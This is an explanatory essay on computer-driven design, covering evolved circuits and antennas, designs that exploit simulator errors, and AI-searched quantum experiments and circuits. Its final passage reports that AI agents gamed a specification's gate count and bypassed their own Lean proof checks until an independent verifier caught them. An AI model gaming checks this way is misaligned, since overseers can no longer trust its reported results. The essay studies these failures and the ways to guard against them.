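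The available success rates are very high. In the earlier study, the first or second run produced a satisfactory design for each of the six circuits. Koza, Jones and colleagues (2004), in *Toward Industrial-Strength Automated Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, report a 100% success rate on the six recent patents. If nearly every run succeeds, the number of results depends largely on how many problems the researchers set up. A proper test would run the same software on the same problems with different amounts of computing and report the failures. Koza's record shows that fast evaluation made larger designs possible, but not how much of the progress it caused.

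### An antenna for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission launched three satellites, each about half a meter wide, to study how solar activity affects Earth's magnetic field. Each satellite carried two antennas, one on top and one on the bottom. A contractor designed an antenna by conventional methods, and a group at NASA's Ames Research Center independently evolved another. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes the first version of the evolved antenna.

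The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit into a cylinder about 15 centimeters high and wide. It also had two main electrical requirements. The first limited how much signal the antenna reflected back into the cable, which engineers measure with the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR). A ratio of 1 means no reflection. The limits were 1.2 at the transmitting frequency and 1.5 at the receiving frequency, which correspond to reflecting about 1% and 4% of the power. The second set a minimum *gain*, the strength of the signal in a given direction compared with an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. The gain had to be at least 0 decibels, the level of the ideal antenna, at all angles between 40 and 80 degrees from the antenna's axis.

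Each candidate was a tree of drawing commands. "Forward" added a straight piece of wire of a given length and thickness, and three "rotate" commands changed the direction of the next piece. Where the tree branched, the wire did too. The program built one arm this way and copied it three times to make a four-armed antenna.

A simulator called NEC4 calculated each antenna's reflection and gain, and the search tried to lower the score

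F = vswr × gain error × outliers.

The first factor is the product of the reflection ratios at the two frequencies, with a penalty added to high ones. At the receiving frequency, a ratio of 1.5 counts as 2.0, while 1.2 is unchanged. Any ratio below 1.1 counts as 1.1, so reducing reflection further does not improve the factor. Gain is measured in steps of five degrees, and the gain error grows with every shortfall below 0.5 decibels. The last factor grows with the number of directions in which the antenna's gain barely reaches 0 decibels or falls below it.

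The target of 0.5 decibels left a margin for simulator error, since the mission required only 0 decibels. To allow for imprecise manufacturing, the program scored each antenna several times with small random changes to its angles and wire thicknesses, and kept the worst score. Simulating the whole satellite would have been too slow, so during the search NEC4 modeled the satellite's top as an infinite metal sheet. Lohn and colleagues then checked the best designs on a sheet of the right size and shape. The initial design took about 10 hours of computing, according to SpaceNews' *NASA artificial intelligence (AI) software*.

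The researchers built the winning antenna and measured it in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. Its gain met the requirements. Its reflection was slightly too high, which they blamed on a mismatch in the test equipment.

While the antenna was going through flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, so the antenna also needed a gain of at least −5 decibels at angles from 0 to 40 degrees. The four-armed design could not meet this requirement because its symmetry leaves it with no signal along its axis. In the redesign described by Linden, Hornby and colleagues, the team switched to a single arm and ruled out forks, which had been difficult to make precisely. Because the satellites spin at about 40 turns a minute, they also replaced the outlier factor with one that rewarded even gain all the way round. Within a month they had evolved and built a new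 antenna, and chamber tests confirmed that it met the requirements. It became the first computer-evolved hardware in space on March 22, 2006, and worked throughout the mission.

On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of the contractor's antennas achieved 38% efficiency. A pair with one contractor's antenna and one evolved antenna reached 80%, and a pair of evolved antennas reached 93%. The first evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, and the contractor's took about five.

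These numbers come from the team that evolved the antenna, and they compare only one project of each kind. The contractor also had a different target, a separate list of desired gains that favored directions near the horizon. The mission's managers accepted the resulting antenna even though it did not strictly meet the formal requirements. So the efficiency figures show that the evolved antennas suited this satellite better, but not that evolution generally beats an expert with the same target. The quick redesign is good evidence of flexibility, though nobody reported how long the contractor would have needed for it.

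### Why these simulations held up, and where progress stalled

Evolved designs often exploited errors in cruder simulators, but the antenna designs worked when built. The physics of radio waves around metal wires is well understood, and engineers already relied on the same simulation software. The ST5 team also left margins for error and measured the finished antenna.

The same group took similar precautions with an antenna for TDRS-C, a NASA communications satellite. Linden and colleagues ran about 150 evolutionary searches, improved the best design from each by hill climbing, and then applied hill climbing again to the 23 best results. The three stages together could use up to about 25 million simulations. The group aimed for a quarter of a decibel more gain than the specification required. One design exceeded the specification, and the group refined it with a more accurate simulator before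 building it. Its measured performance largely agreed with the simulation.

The evidence for the evolved circuits was weaker. Koza and colleagues checked the circuits in a second, commercial simulator but did not report building them. That simulator was a descendant of SPICE, so the two simulators probably shared some errors.

By 2004 Koza's group was trying to work out what its circuits lacked for industrial use. It had rarely scored circuits on more than four measurements, and it had tested each one in only one setup. A commercial amplifier has to work at different temperatures and supply voltages, with different inputs and loads, and despite variations in manufacturing. Testing every combination of high and low values for these five conditions takes 32 simulations instead of one. At that rate, an 80-hour run would take 107 days. The scores also left out the physical layout of the chip,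 where nearby wires can interfere with each other.

Koza's group had withheld basic engineering knowledge from the search to show what evolution could do without it. In their 2004 presentation, Koza and colleagues proposed adding some, such as known useful subcircuits. They cited an amplifier experiment by Thanwa Sripramong at Imperial College, in which one search without a library of subcircuits used at least 2 million evaluations, while three searches with a library needed between 80,000 and 95,000. The library saved more than 95% of the evaluations by improving the candidates, and checking each one took as much computation as before. Kannappan and colleagues later warned that withholding expert knowledge makes a result look more impressive but may greatly reduce the number of useful results.

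## When evolution exploits errors in the simulator, 1994 to 2018

The search that produced the ST5 antennas used an accurate simulator. A cruder simulator is more likely to mislead a search than an engineer who tests a handful of designs, because an error that raises a candidate's score also makes the search more likely to select it.

### The error in the winning score

Suppose a program searches for the fastest walking robot. The candidates' true speeds follow a bell curve with an average of 20 centimeters per second and a standard deviation of 4. The simulator adds an error to each speed. The errors average zero, have a standard deviation of 3 and are unrelated to the true speeds. A robot picked at random has an expected error of zero, but the robot with the highest simulated speed probably has a positive error that accounts for part of its lead.

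The simulated speeds have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5. Let m(N) be the average maximum of N draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner's expected error is then

(3² / 5) × m(N) = 1.8 × m(N).

| Robots tried, N | m(N) | Winner's simulated speed | Winner's true speed | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 27.7 | 24.9 | 2.8 |
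| 100 | 2.51 | 32.5 | 28.0 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 36.2 | 30.4 | 5.8 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 41.9 | 34.0 | 7.9 |

The simulator exaggerates more and more, but the true speed also rises, so the extra searching still pays.

A rare, large error does more damage. Suppose instead that the simulator is exact for all but one robot in 10,000, and overstates that robot's speed by 50 centimeters per second. A search through 100 robots has a 1% chance of including an affected robot, and the winner's true speed averages about 30 centimeters per second. A search through 100,000 robots includes about ten affected robots, and one of them almost certainly wins. The larger search is effectively choosing the best of those ten, so its winner's true speed averages only about 26 centimeters per second, despite a thousand times as much computing.

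Evolutionary search makes simulator errors a bigger problem, because a candidate that exploits an error usually passes the exploit on to its offspring. If the number of copies doubles every generation, a single exploit can fill a population of 300 in nine generations.

### Free energy from the time step

*Euler's method*, the simplest rule for advancing a physics simulation by one time step, treats the speed and force at the start of the step as constant until the end. When a limb swings outward, the force pulling it back should grow during the step. Euler's method leaves out that growth, so the limb swings slightly too far and gains energy it should not have.

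If the limb swings like a weight on a spring, each simulation step multiplies its energy by 1 + (2πfh)², where f is the number of swings per second and h is the step length in seconds. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a limb that swings once a second gains 4% in energy every second. At ten swings a second, its energy grows about 51-fold every second. A real limb would gain no energy without work from its muscles, and water would slow it down.

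Karl Sims ran into this problem in 1994 when he evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories from researchers, reports that his first swimming simulator used Euler's method. The method worked well for ordinary motion, but some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Sims switched to a method that estimates its own error and shortens the time step when necessary, though it needs several force calculations per step instead of one.

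Sims's jumping creatures exploited a bug in the collision code. When a creature knocked two of its own corners together in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air, though a real body can't lift itself by pushing on itself. These exploits were easy to see on screen, and *Evolved Virtual Creatures* offers a video that includes outtakes of them.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used shorter time steps for robots with more cells, on the assumption that these were less stable. The search produced robots of only a few cells, which got long steps. Between steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with a corrective force, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

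A longer time step lets a falling cell sink deeper into the ground before the simulator pushes it back out. A cell falling at half a meter per second can sink half a millimeter in a thousandth of a second, or five millimeters in a hundredth. If the corrective force acts like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step can return 100 times as much. Real ground would stop the cell at the surface and return no more energy than the cell had on impact. Cheney's group adjusted the time-step formula, added damping on contact with the ground and raised the minimum size of a robot.

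### Other errors in the model

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved controllers for the braking cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. A good controller stops the plane quickly without putting too much stress on the hook, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He was suspicious and checked the evolutionary program, but found no bug, so he looked at the simulator. The winning controllers created forces too large for the computer to store, and the stored number sometimes rolled over to zero, much as a 16-bit counter goes from 65,535 back to 0. The simulator then calculated no stress on a plane that the force would have wrecked.

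Fixing one error may only lead the search to another. William Punch worked with physicists to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and they scored candidates with a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The top-scoring candidate had every atom at the same point in space. After the physicists ruled that out, the next winner broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

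Simulators that learn from data have errors too. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained neural networks to imitate the video game Doom and then evolved a player inside the imitation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this player moved in ways that kept the monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed, which does not happen in the real game. Players like this one usually fail in the real game because they succeed by steering the imitation into situations that its training data did not cover.

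A more accurate simulator would have prevented all of these exploits, but it cannot correct a badly chosen score. Sims first scored walking by a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, which moved them quickly for a moment. The simulated physics was correct, because real towers also fall, so Sims changed the test to let each creature settle before the measurement began.

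### Evolution on real hardware

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) avoided simulator error by evolving a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and connections can be reconfigured by software. He used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's cells, configured by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1,000-hertz tone from a 10,000-hertz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock, and the tones' periods were about 100,000 times longer than the few nanoseconds each cell takes to react.

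To test a candidate, Thompson loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts of the tones in random order. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The equipment that averaged the voltage responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so a circuit that just copied its input to its output scored above zero, and the search got stuck on such circuits. Thompson added two calibration constants that reduced their score to zero.

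Testing 5,000 generations of 50 circuits at five seconds each takes about 14.5 days, and the whole experiment lasted two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of those cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suggested that they acted through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. A simulator of the chip's digital logic would have left out both effects, so it could not have predicted that the circuit would work.

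The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree range of temperatures in the experiment, centered on about 31°C, but at 43°C and 23.5°C its output sometimes flickered to the wrong value. When Thompson moved the circuit to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance, which took about seven hours at five seconds per test.

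In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell described trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, at 25,000 hertz. They left out capacitors, which usually set the frequency in such circuits, to see what else the search would use. According to Dharna and colleagues, the score rewarded circuits for any measurable output, for a frequency close to the target, and for keeping that frequency steady. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but the oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly.

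The circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own wave. The evaluator sampled the output for only two milliseconds, compared with five seconds in Thompson's test, and the radio signals were stable during that short sample. A longer sample would have exposed the fluctuations but slowed every evaluation.

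Both circuits did what the equipment measured. The mistake was to assume that they would behave the same on other chips, at other temperatures and in other rooms. In Bird and Layzell's case, it was also a mistake to assume that two milliseconds were enough to recognize an oscillator.

### Remedies and their cost

Thompson proposed testing each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. A circuit that relied on the quirks of one chip would then score badly on the others. He expected the extra tests not to slow the search because the chips could run in parallel, but he was not certain the approach would work.

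Nick Jakobi, also at the University of Sussex, applied a similar idea to simulated robots. In 1995 he, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot called Khepera in simulations with no noise, realistic sensor and motor noise, or twice the realistic level. Controllers evolved with realistic noise transferred best to the real robot. Jakobi's later *minimal simulations* model only the features that the desired behavior depends on, such as the distance to a wall. Everything else varies at random from trial to trial, so a controller that relies on it will sometimes fail. Controllers from these simulations worked on real robots, including a Khepera that had to turn at a junction toward the side where it had earlier passed a light.

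This requires several trials for each candidate. In the walking example with bell-shaped errors, suppose that the simulator's parameters vary enough to make its errors independent between trials. Averaging nine trials then cuts the standard deviation of the error from 3 to 1, but 1,000 simulations now cover only 111 robots. The winner's expected error falls from 5.8 to 0.6, while its true speed falls only slightly, from 30.4 to 29.9.

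Varying the trials helps more against bugs that occur rarely but have large effects. If a bug helps a robot in only half of the trials, and the robot is scored on its worst result, only one exploit in 512 will work in all nine trials. But the trials must vary in a way that changes whether the bug helps the robot. If all nine have the same error in the collision code, they will all reward the same exploit.

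Researchers who train robots in simulation often randomize physical parameters such as friction and mass, which can greatly increase the amount of training needed. In 2018 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block between its fingers. Reaching the same performance in simulation took about 100 years of simulated experience with randomization, compared with about three years without it. On the real hand, the controller trained with randomization typically managed about 13 turns in a row, while the one trained without it typically failed at the first attempt.

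Re-testing the winners in a finer simulator takes less computing time. If the finer simulator is 100 times slower, checking the best 100 of 100,000 candidates adds 10% to the search's computing time. In the example with the rare bug, about ten of those 100 would be exploits, and the second check would leave about 90 sound robots. But in an evolved population, all of the top 100 may descend from the same exploit. The finer check then has to run during the search, while it can still change which candidates have offspring.

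Another option is to search only for behavior that the simulator handles well. Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack built real robots from crawlers they had evolved in simulation. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* lists their simulator as one for *quasi-static* motion, which is slow enough for momentum to be negligible. Such a simulator rules out the fast twitching that drove Sims's swimmers, but also running and jumping.

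Physical tests catch errors that every simulator shares, but they are usually the most expensive. Antoine Cully and colleagues reduced the number they needed by first using simulated evolution to collect a large variety of gaits for a six-legged robot. When the real robot was damaged, it tried some of these gaits, using the results to choose the next, and in less than two minutes it found one that worked. The simulation could be inaccurate for any particular gait, as long as the collection included one that worked.

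The easiest remedy is to look at the winning solutions. Animations revealed how Sims's creatures exploited the simulator, and an oscilloscope revealed the radio. Lehman and colleagues recommend that researchers regularly watch their simulated solutions. This requires no extra evaluations, but it takes a person's time and works only when the exploit looks wrong. Feldt noticed his exploit because the search had succeeded too quickly.

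### How common are such exploits?

Readers cannot answer this question from the two collections of stories. For the 2018 collection, Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on digital evolution researchers' mailing lists, received 90 and published 32. For the sequel, Dharna and colleagues asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, especially in ways that might be unsafe. They published 26 stories, 16 of them new and 10 from public sources. Not all of these are exploits, and some are successes, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo.

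Neither group counted the experiments in which nothing surprising happened, so ninety submissions could come from a few hundred projects or many thousands. People are also more likely to remember and send in a good story than a dull one. Ordinary papers, by contrast, make exploits look rarer than they are, because researchers usually fix an exploit, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying how often researchers are surprised, but a log of every run would be even better.

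The stories suggest where to look for errors in a simulator, but they don't establish how common those errors are. Faulty collision handling helped both Sims's jumpers and Cheney's soft robots. When OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, an established physics engine, it also let the hiders push ramps out through the walls so that the seekers could not use them. These three independent cases are a good reason to test collision handling before starting a search.

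Retellings can also change details. Thompson measured perfect operation of his circuit over a ten-degree range and only occasional errors outside it, but Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only in the lab's specific temperature conditions. They also write that it exploited the manufacturing peculiarities of its chip. Thompson had not yet tried the circuit on a second chip when he wrote the 1996 paper.

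## Quantum experiments and circuits designed against classical simulators, 1998 to 2026

Quantum mechanics is one of the best-tested theories in physics, so a simulator based on it gives a search fewer errors to exploit than the simulators of Sims or Feldt did. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it requires on an ordinary ("classical") computer.

A *qubit*, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, called a superposition. Two complex numbers called *amplitudes* describe the qubit, one for each value, and the squared size of an amplitude is the probability of reading its value. Two qubits have four possible readings, so they need four amplitudes, and n qubits need 2^n. A general simulator stores all the amplitudes and updates them after every *gate*, the basic operation of a quantum circuit. The table assumes 16 bytes per amplitude and a computer that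 updates ten billion amplitudes a second.

| Qubits | Amplitudes | Memory | Time per gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kilobytes | 0.1 microseconds |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 17 megabytes | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 17 gigabytes | 0.1 seconds |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 terabytes | 1.8 minutes |
| 50 | 1.13 quadrillion | 18 petabytes | 31 hours |

Each added qubit doubles the computation needed to check a candidate, so a computer a thousand times larger and faster can handle only about ten more qubits. Most searches have therefore used small systems or special circuits that are easy to simulate.

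### Evolved quantum algorithms

Koza's list of 76 human-competitive results includes four quantum algorithms that Lee Spector, Howard Barnum, Herbert Bernstein and a colleague evolved between 1998 and 2000. Two beat classical algorithms on known test problems, and the other two beat every published result on a pair of logic problems.

The simpler logic problem concerns an unknown function f that takes 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. The algorithm may call f once and must decide whether at least one of f(0) and f(1) is 1. A classical program can check only one of the two values. Its best strategy is to pick an input at random and answer yes if f returns 1. If f returns 0, it should still answer yes a third of the time. This strategy is wrong a third of the time for the worst choice of f. A quantum program can call f on a superposition of 0 and 1, and the evolved program made fewer errors.

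Such a program is easy to check because there are only four possible functions, and two qubits can hold the input and output. But there are 2^(2^n) functions of n bits, which is 65,536 for four bits and 4.3 billion for five, so the number of tests grows even faster than the computation each one requires. A search can check only the smallest versions of a problem completely, and a proof is needed to show that the method works for larger ones.

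### Melvin's optical experiments

*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes Melvin, a program that designs experiments with *entangled* photons, whose joint state can't be fully described by listing their individual states. Each photon carries information in the number of twists in its light wave. This can be any whole number, positive or negative, so a photon can have many more values than a qubit's two.

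Melvin places parts at random along six paths. The parts are beam splitters, mirrors, prisms, holograms that add twists to the light, and sorters that separate photons with even and odd numbers of twists. Two crystals each supply a pair of entangled photons, which fill four of the paths, and the other two start empty. This setup allows about 10^15 arrangements.

Instead of storing amplitudes as decimals, Melvin writes the state as a formula and applies a replacement rule for each part. If a[ℓ] is a photon with ℓ twists in path a, the rules for a beam splitter between paths a and b are

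a[ℓ] → (b[ℓ] + i·a[−ℓ]) / √2

b[ℓ] → (a[ℓ] + i·b[−ℓ]) / √2,

where i is the square root of −1. Suppose one photon arrives in each path, in the state a[3]·b[−3]. Replacing both and multiplying out gives

½ (b[3]·a[−3] + i·b[3]² + i·a[−3]² + i²·a[−3]·b[3]).

Because i² is −1, the first and last terms cancel. The remaining terms have both photons in path b or both in path a, so the photons always leave by the same path. This is the Hong–Ou–Mandel effect.

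After the last part, one photon serves as a trigger, and Melvin calculates how the other three are entangled. It reports an arrangement only if none of the three is independent of the others and the entanglement is as strong as possible. In about 150 hours on a laptop, it found 51 designs for states with different kinds of entanglement. One was the first feasible design for a three-valued *GHZ state*, in which the three photons all have the value 0, all have 1 or all have 2. Even at a thousand arrangements a second, Melvin would have tried only about one in two million of the possible arrangements in those 150 hours.

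In 50 of the 51 designs, one path from the crystals never mixes with another, which was new to Krenn and colleagues. The unmixed path excludes events in which one crystal emits two pairs and the other emits none. In these events, the detector on that path receives either no photon or two. If it receives two, only two remain for the other three detectors. Either way, the four detectors can't all fire, so the event isn't counted.

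Melvin can also save a solution as a new part. In a second task, it searched for optics that take a photon through a fixed cycle of states. It found no three-step or eight-step cycle in 250 hours without saved parts, but with them it found the three-step cycle in an average of 90 minutes and the eight-step one in three and a half hours. As with Sripramong's library of amplifier subcircuits, the improvement came from better candidates, not faster checks.

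Krenn and colleagues were already building several of the designs in 2015. Manuel Erhard and others in the Vienna group later produced the three-valued GHZ state in the laboratory. Krenn, Erhard and Anton Zeilinger report in their 2020 review, *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments*, that researchers have carried out many computer-designed experiments. According to Dharna and colleagues, search programs also produced designs for experiments that people first dismissed as impossible and later validated. The simulator was accurate in those cases, unlike the one Feldt found to be faulty after he became suspicious of his aircraft-braking controllers.

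### Graphs, detectors and families of experiments

Melvin's successor, Theseus, represents an experiment as a graph. Each point is a detector, and each line is a source that can send one photon to each of the two detectors it joins. When every detector registers exactly one photon, the sources that fired form a *perfect matching*, a set of lines that touches each point once. Every perfect matching adds a term to the output state.

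Four detectors a, b, c and d have three perfect matchings: ab with cd, ac with bd, and ad with bc. If the sources in the first matching emit photons with the value 0, those in the second with 1 and those in the third with 2, the result is a three-valued GHZ state of four photons. Each source has an adjustable strength, so Theseus can calculate which small changes in strength bring the state closer to the target, whereas Melvin tried setups at random. Theseus then removes unnecessary sources, which often leaves a graph simple enough for a person to understand.

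*Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) applied a later version to a wide range of tasks. The amount of computation still grows quickly with the number of photons. If every pair of detectors has a source, there are 945 perfect matchings for ten detectors and about 655 million for twenty.

Gravitational-wave detectors are much larger but easier to simulate. They use laser light to measure tiny changes in the length of arms several kilometers long. The light is so bright that a simulator can track whole beams and their small fluctuations instead of an amplitude for every combination of photons. In 2025 Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published designs that, in simulation, could observe up to 50 times as much space as the best known designs. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, that means seeing up to about 3.7 times as far. Nobody has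 built a full-scale detector from these designs.

Sören Arlt, Krenn and colleagues trained a language model to write short Python programs that each take a size N and return an experimental design for that size. A simulator can check the first few sizes, and a program that passes probably works for larger ones too, but a finite number of tests cannot prove that it works for every size. Since the program is short and readable, a physicist has a reasonable chance of proving this.

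### Noise, loss and alignment

Melvin's calculation assumes that the photons are identical apart from their paths and twists. The two terms in the beam-splitter example cancel only if this is true. Small differences in color or arrival time, or a slightly misaligned mirror, make the photons partly distinguishable. If their overlap is 90%, they leave the beam splitter by different paths 5% of the time, while the simulator gives a probability of zero.

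Real equipment also loses photons. If each photon has a 20% chance of reaching and triggering its detector, the experiment records one in 625 four-photon events and about one in ten million ten-photon events. Experimenters discard the incomplete events, so loss mainly makes the experiment slower. But a search that scores only the final state does not favor designs that produce it more often.

Adding noise to a simulation of qubits increases the memory or time it needs. A full description of n noisy qubits takes 4^n numbers, so 15 noisy qubits need as much memory as 30 perfect ones. Averaging many runs with random errors saves memory but takes more time.

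Error-correction circuits are an exception, because classical computers can simulate most of their gates quickly. In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that decode errors in a code that uses 72 qubits to protect 12 qubits' worth of data. They tested the programs on runs not used in the search. This guards against programs that merely fit the earlier runs, but if both sets of runs come from the same simulator, the test cannot reveal a mistake in that simulator's noise model.

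Classical simulators don't include every source of noise in real quantum hardware. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve suggested circuits for simulating molecules on Google's Willow quantum processor, and that these circuits had a tenth of the error of earlier optimized ones.

### Counting T gates without a simulation

Some searches for larger circuits avoid simulation altogether. Quantum computers with error correction use two kinds of gates. *Clifford gates*, such as the CNOT gate, which flips one qubit if another is 1, require relatively few resources. A classical computer can efficiently simulate a circuit made only of Clifford gates. General-purpose computing also needs a gate such as the *T gate*, which multiplies the amplitude of 1 by e^(iπ/4), an eighth of a full turn. A T gate requires about 100 times the resources of a CNOT between neighboring qubits, so designers try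 to use as few T gates as possible.

Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor*, automated this with AlphaTensor-Quantum. It relies on a compact description of circuits made of CNOT and T gates. In such a circuit, each T gate acts on the exclusive-or (⊕) of some of the inputs, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. For example, a gate called CCZ reverses the sign of an amplitude only when x, y and z are all 1. That is four eighths of a turn, and

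4xyz = x + y + z − (x⊕y) − (x⊕z) − (y⊕z) + (x⊕y⊕z).

Each of the seven terms on the right takes one T gate or its inverse.

The *signature tensor* of an N-qubit circuit is an N × N × N table of bits. The entry for inputs i, j and k is 1 if an odd number of T gates involve all three. In the CCZ example, four gates involve x, two involve both x and y, and one involves all three inputs, so only the entries for x, y and z together are 1. Two circuits of this type do the same thing, apart from Clifford gates, exactly when their tables match.

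This makes the check exact, and it takes little computation. The largest circuit Ruiz and colleagues used had 72 qubits, for which the table has 373,248 entries. A general simulator would need about 4.7 × 10^21 amplitudes. Reducing the number of T gates then means building the same table from fewer gates. This is a form of tensor decomposition, the problem that DeepMind's earlier AlphaTensor tackled for matrix multiplication. AlphaTensor-Quantum treats it as a game in which each move removes one gate's contribution from the table and loses a point, and the game ends when only zeros remain. A neural network learns from the results which moves to try.

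The scoring also accounts for *gadgets*, which use spare qubits and measurements to reduce the number of T gates. With a gadget, a Toffoli gate (equivalent to CCZ apart from Clifford gates) counts as two T gates instead of seven. The table gives T counts for some of the benchmark circuits. "Split" marks circuits that AlphaTensor-Quantum had to process in pieces because they exceeded 60 qubits after preparation.

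| Circuit | Best earlier method, no gadgets | AlphaTensor-Quantum, no gadgets | Original circuit, with gadgets | AlphaTensor-Quantum, with gadgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mod 5_4 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Multiplication, field of 2^4 elements | 47 | 39 | 32 | 18 |
| Multiplication, field of 2^10 elements | 350 | 196 | 200 | 92 |
| 8-bit adder (split) | 129 | 139 | 114 | 94 |
| Grover_5 (split) | 44 | 152 | 96 | 66 |
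| QCLA-Adder_10 (split) | 116 | 135 | 68 | 94 |

Without gadgets, AlphaTensor-Quantum matched or beat every earlier method on the circuits it could process whole, but it often lost this advantage on circuits that had to be split. For circuits with at most 20 T gates, a theorem prover confirmed that no decomposition of the same table is shorter than AlphaTensor-Quantum's.

The best gains were in multiplication in finite fields, which is important in cryptography. The original circuits use m² Toffoli gates for a field of 2^m elements. For the sizes tested, up to m = 10, the new ones use roughly m^1.58, the same growth as Karatsuba's fast multiplication method for classical computers. In about eight hours, AlphaTensor-Quantum also halved the resources needed for a standard addition circuit. The result matched a design by Craig Gidney, who found the necessary trick more than a decade after the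 original circuit appeared. The search was not given a description of the trick, but part of the idea was built into how it scored gadgets.

The T count does not measure other resources, such as qubits. To fit circuits into the required form, Ruiz and colleagues replaced some gates with extra qubits, which increased one circuit from five qubits to 43.

### Quantum programs with proofs

The signature tensor can show that two circuits are equivalent, but it does not help with a new algorithm with no existing circuit to match. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) had agents based on Google's Gemini 4 write quantum programs and prove them correct in the proof assistant Lean. Some of the programs use thousands of qubits.

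The proofs work backward from the desired result. If a program must end with x = 6 and its last step adds 1 to x, then x must be 5 before that step. The quantum version does the same with conditions on quantum states. A proof can treat an operation on thousands of qubits as a single symbol, so it doesn't need to list the amplitudes.

For each problem, researchers wrote a specification of what the program must do and how to measure its cost. The agents had to supply the program, a bound on its cost, and proofs that the program was correct and the bound held. For four of the five problems, the cost was the number of error-corrected qubits multiplied by the number of T gates.

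| Problem | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating arcsin | over 1.08 × 10^8 | 3.70 × 10^5 | over 290 times |
| How fusion fuel slows an alpha particle | 5.42 × 10^15 | 4.59 × 10^14 | 11.8 times |
| Motion of electrons and nuclei in a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10^15 | 6.06 × 10^14 | 8.2 times |
| Energy levels of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10^12 | 4.37 × 10^11 | 2.5 times |

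The fifth problem was a version of Grover's search, a quantum method for finding marked items in a list, that makes several queries at once. The quantity to minimize was the expected number of rounds of queries for very long lists. The new programs reduced this number by a factor of up to 2.57 for finding all the marked items, and up to 1.22 for finding any one of them.

In the fusion problem, the proof covers 218 electrons and an alpha particle moving among 216 fixed protons. It shows that the program reproduces their motion to within an error of 0.01 for every physically allowed state of the electrons, returns all spare qubits to 0 and stays within the stated resource limits. It does not show that the program uses the fewest possible resources or that the equations describe real fusion fuel accurately enough. The largest reduction in resources came from the specification's restriction to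 allowed states. In those states, at most two electrons can occupy the same grid point. Using this limit, the program needs 12.8 times fewer repetitions of its main step, although each repetition takes 1.42 times as many T gates.

The proofs do not cover the resource estimates for the earlier methods. For cytochrome P450, Shirobokov and colleagues first improved the published method with newer techniques, which roughly halved the resources it needed and made the comparison fairer. The arcsin comparison is looser. They note that a more recent circuit for one step of the older method could reduce the resources it needs by up to a factor of three, which would lower the new method's advantage from 290-fold to about 100-fold. However, the older method is also less accurate than the new one.

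Most of the arcsin improvement came before any proof. The agents first used a restricted set of gates that keeps each definite input as a single string of bits with a sign, so a test tracks only about a hundred bits instead of 2^100 amplitudes and takes seconds. Searching with these tests reduced the circuit's resource use to 498,168, about 1/217 of the older method's. Switching to Lean reduced it to 415,200 with circuits that the quick tests could still have handled, and then to 369,800 with circuits that they could not. The proof also covers all 2^50 combinations of input and output register values, which are far too many to test one by one.

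Some agents looked for loopholes. One candidate exploited how a specification counted Toffoli gates to lower its score without improving the circuit, and researchers had to rewrite such specifications. Other candidates bypassed the agents' own Lean checks, but a separate verifier, which compared every submission with the original specification, rejected them.

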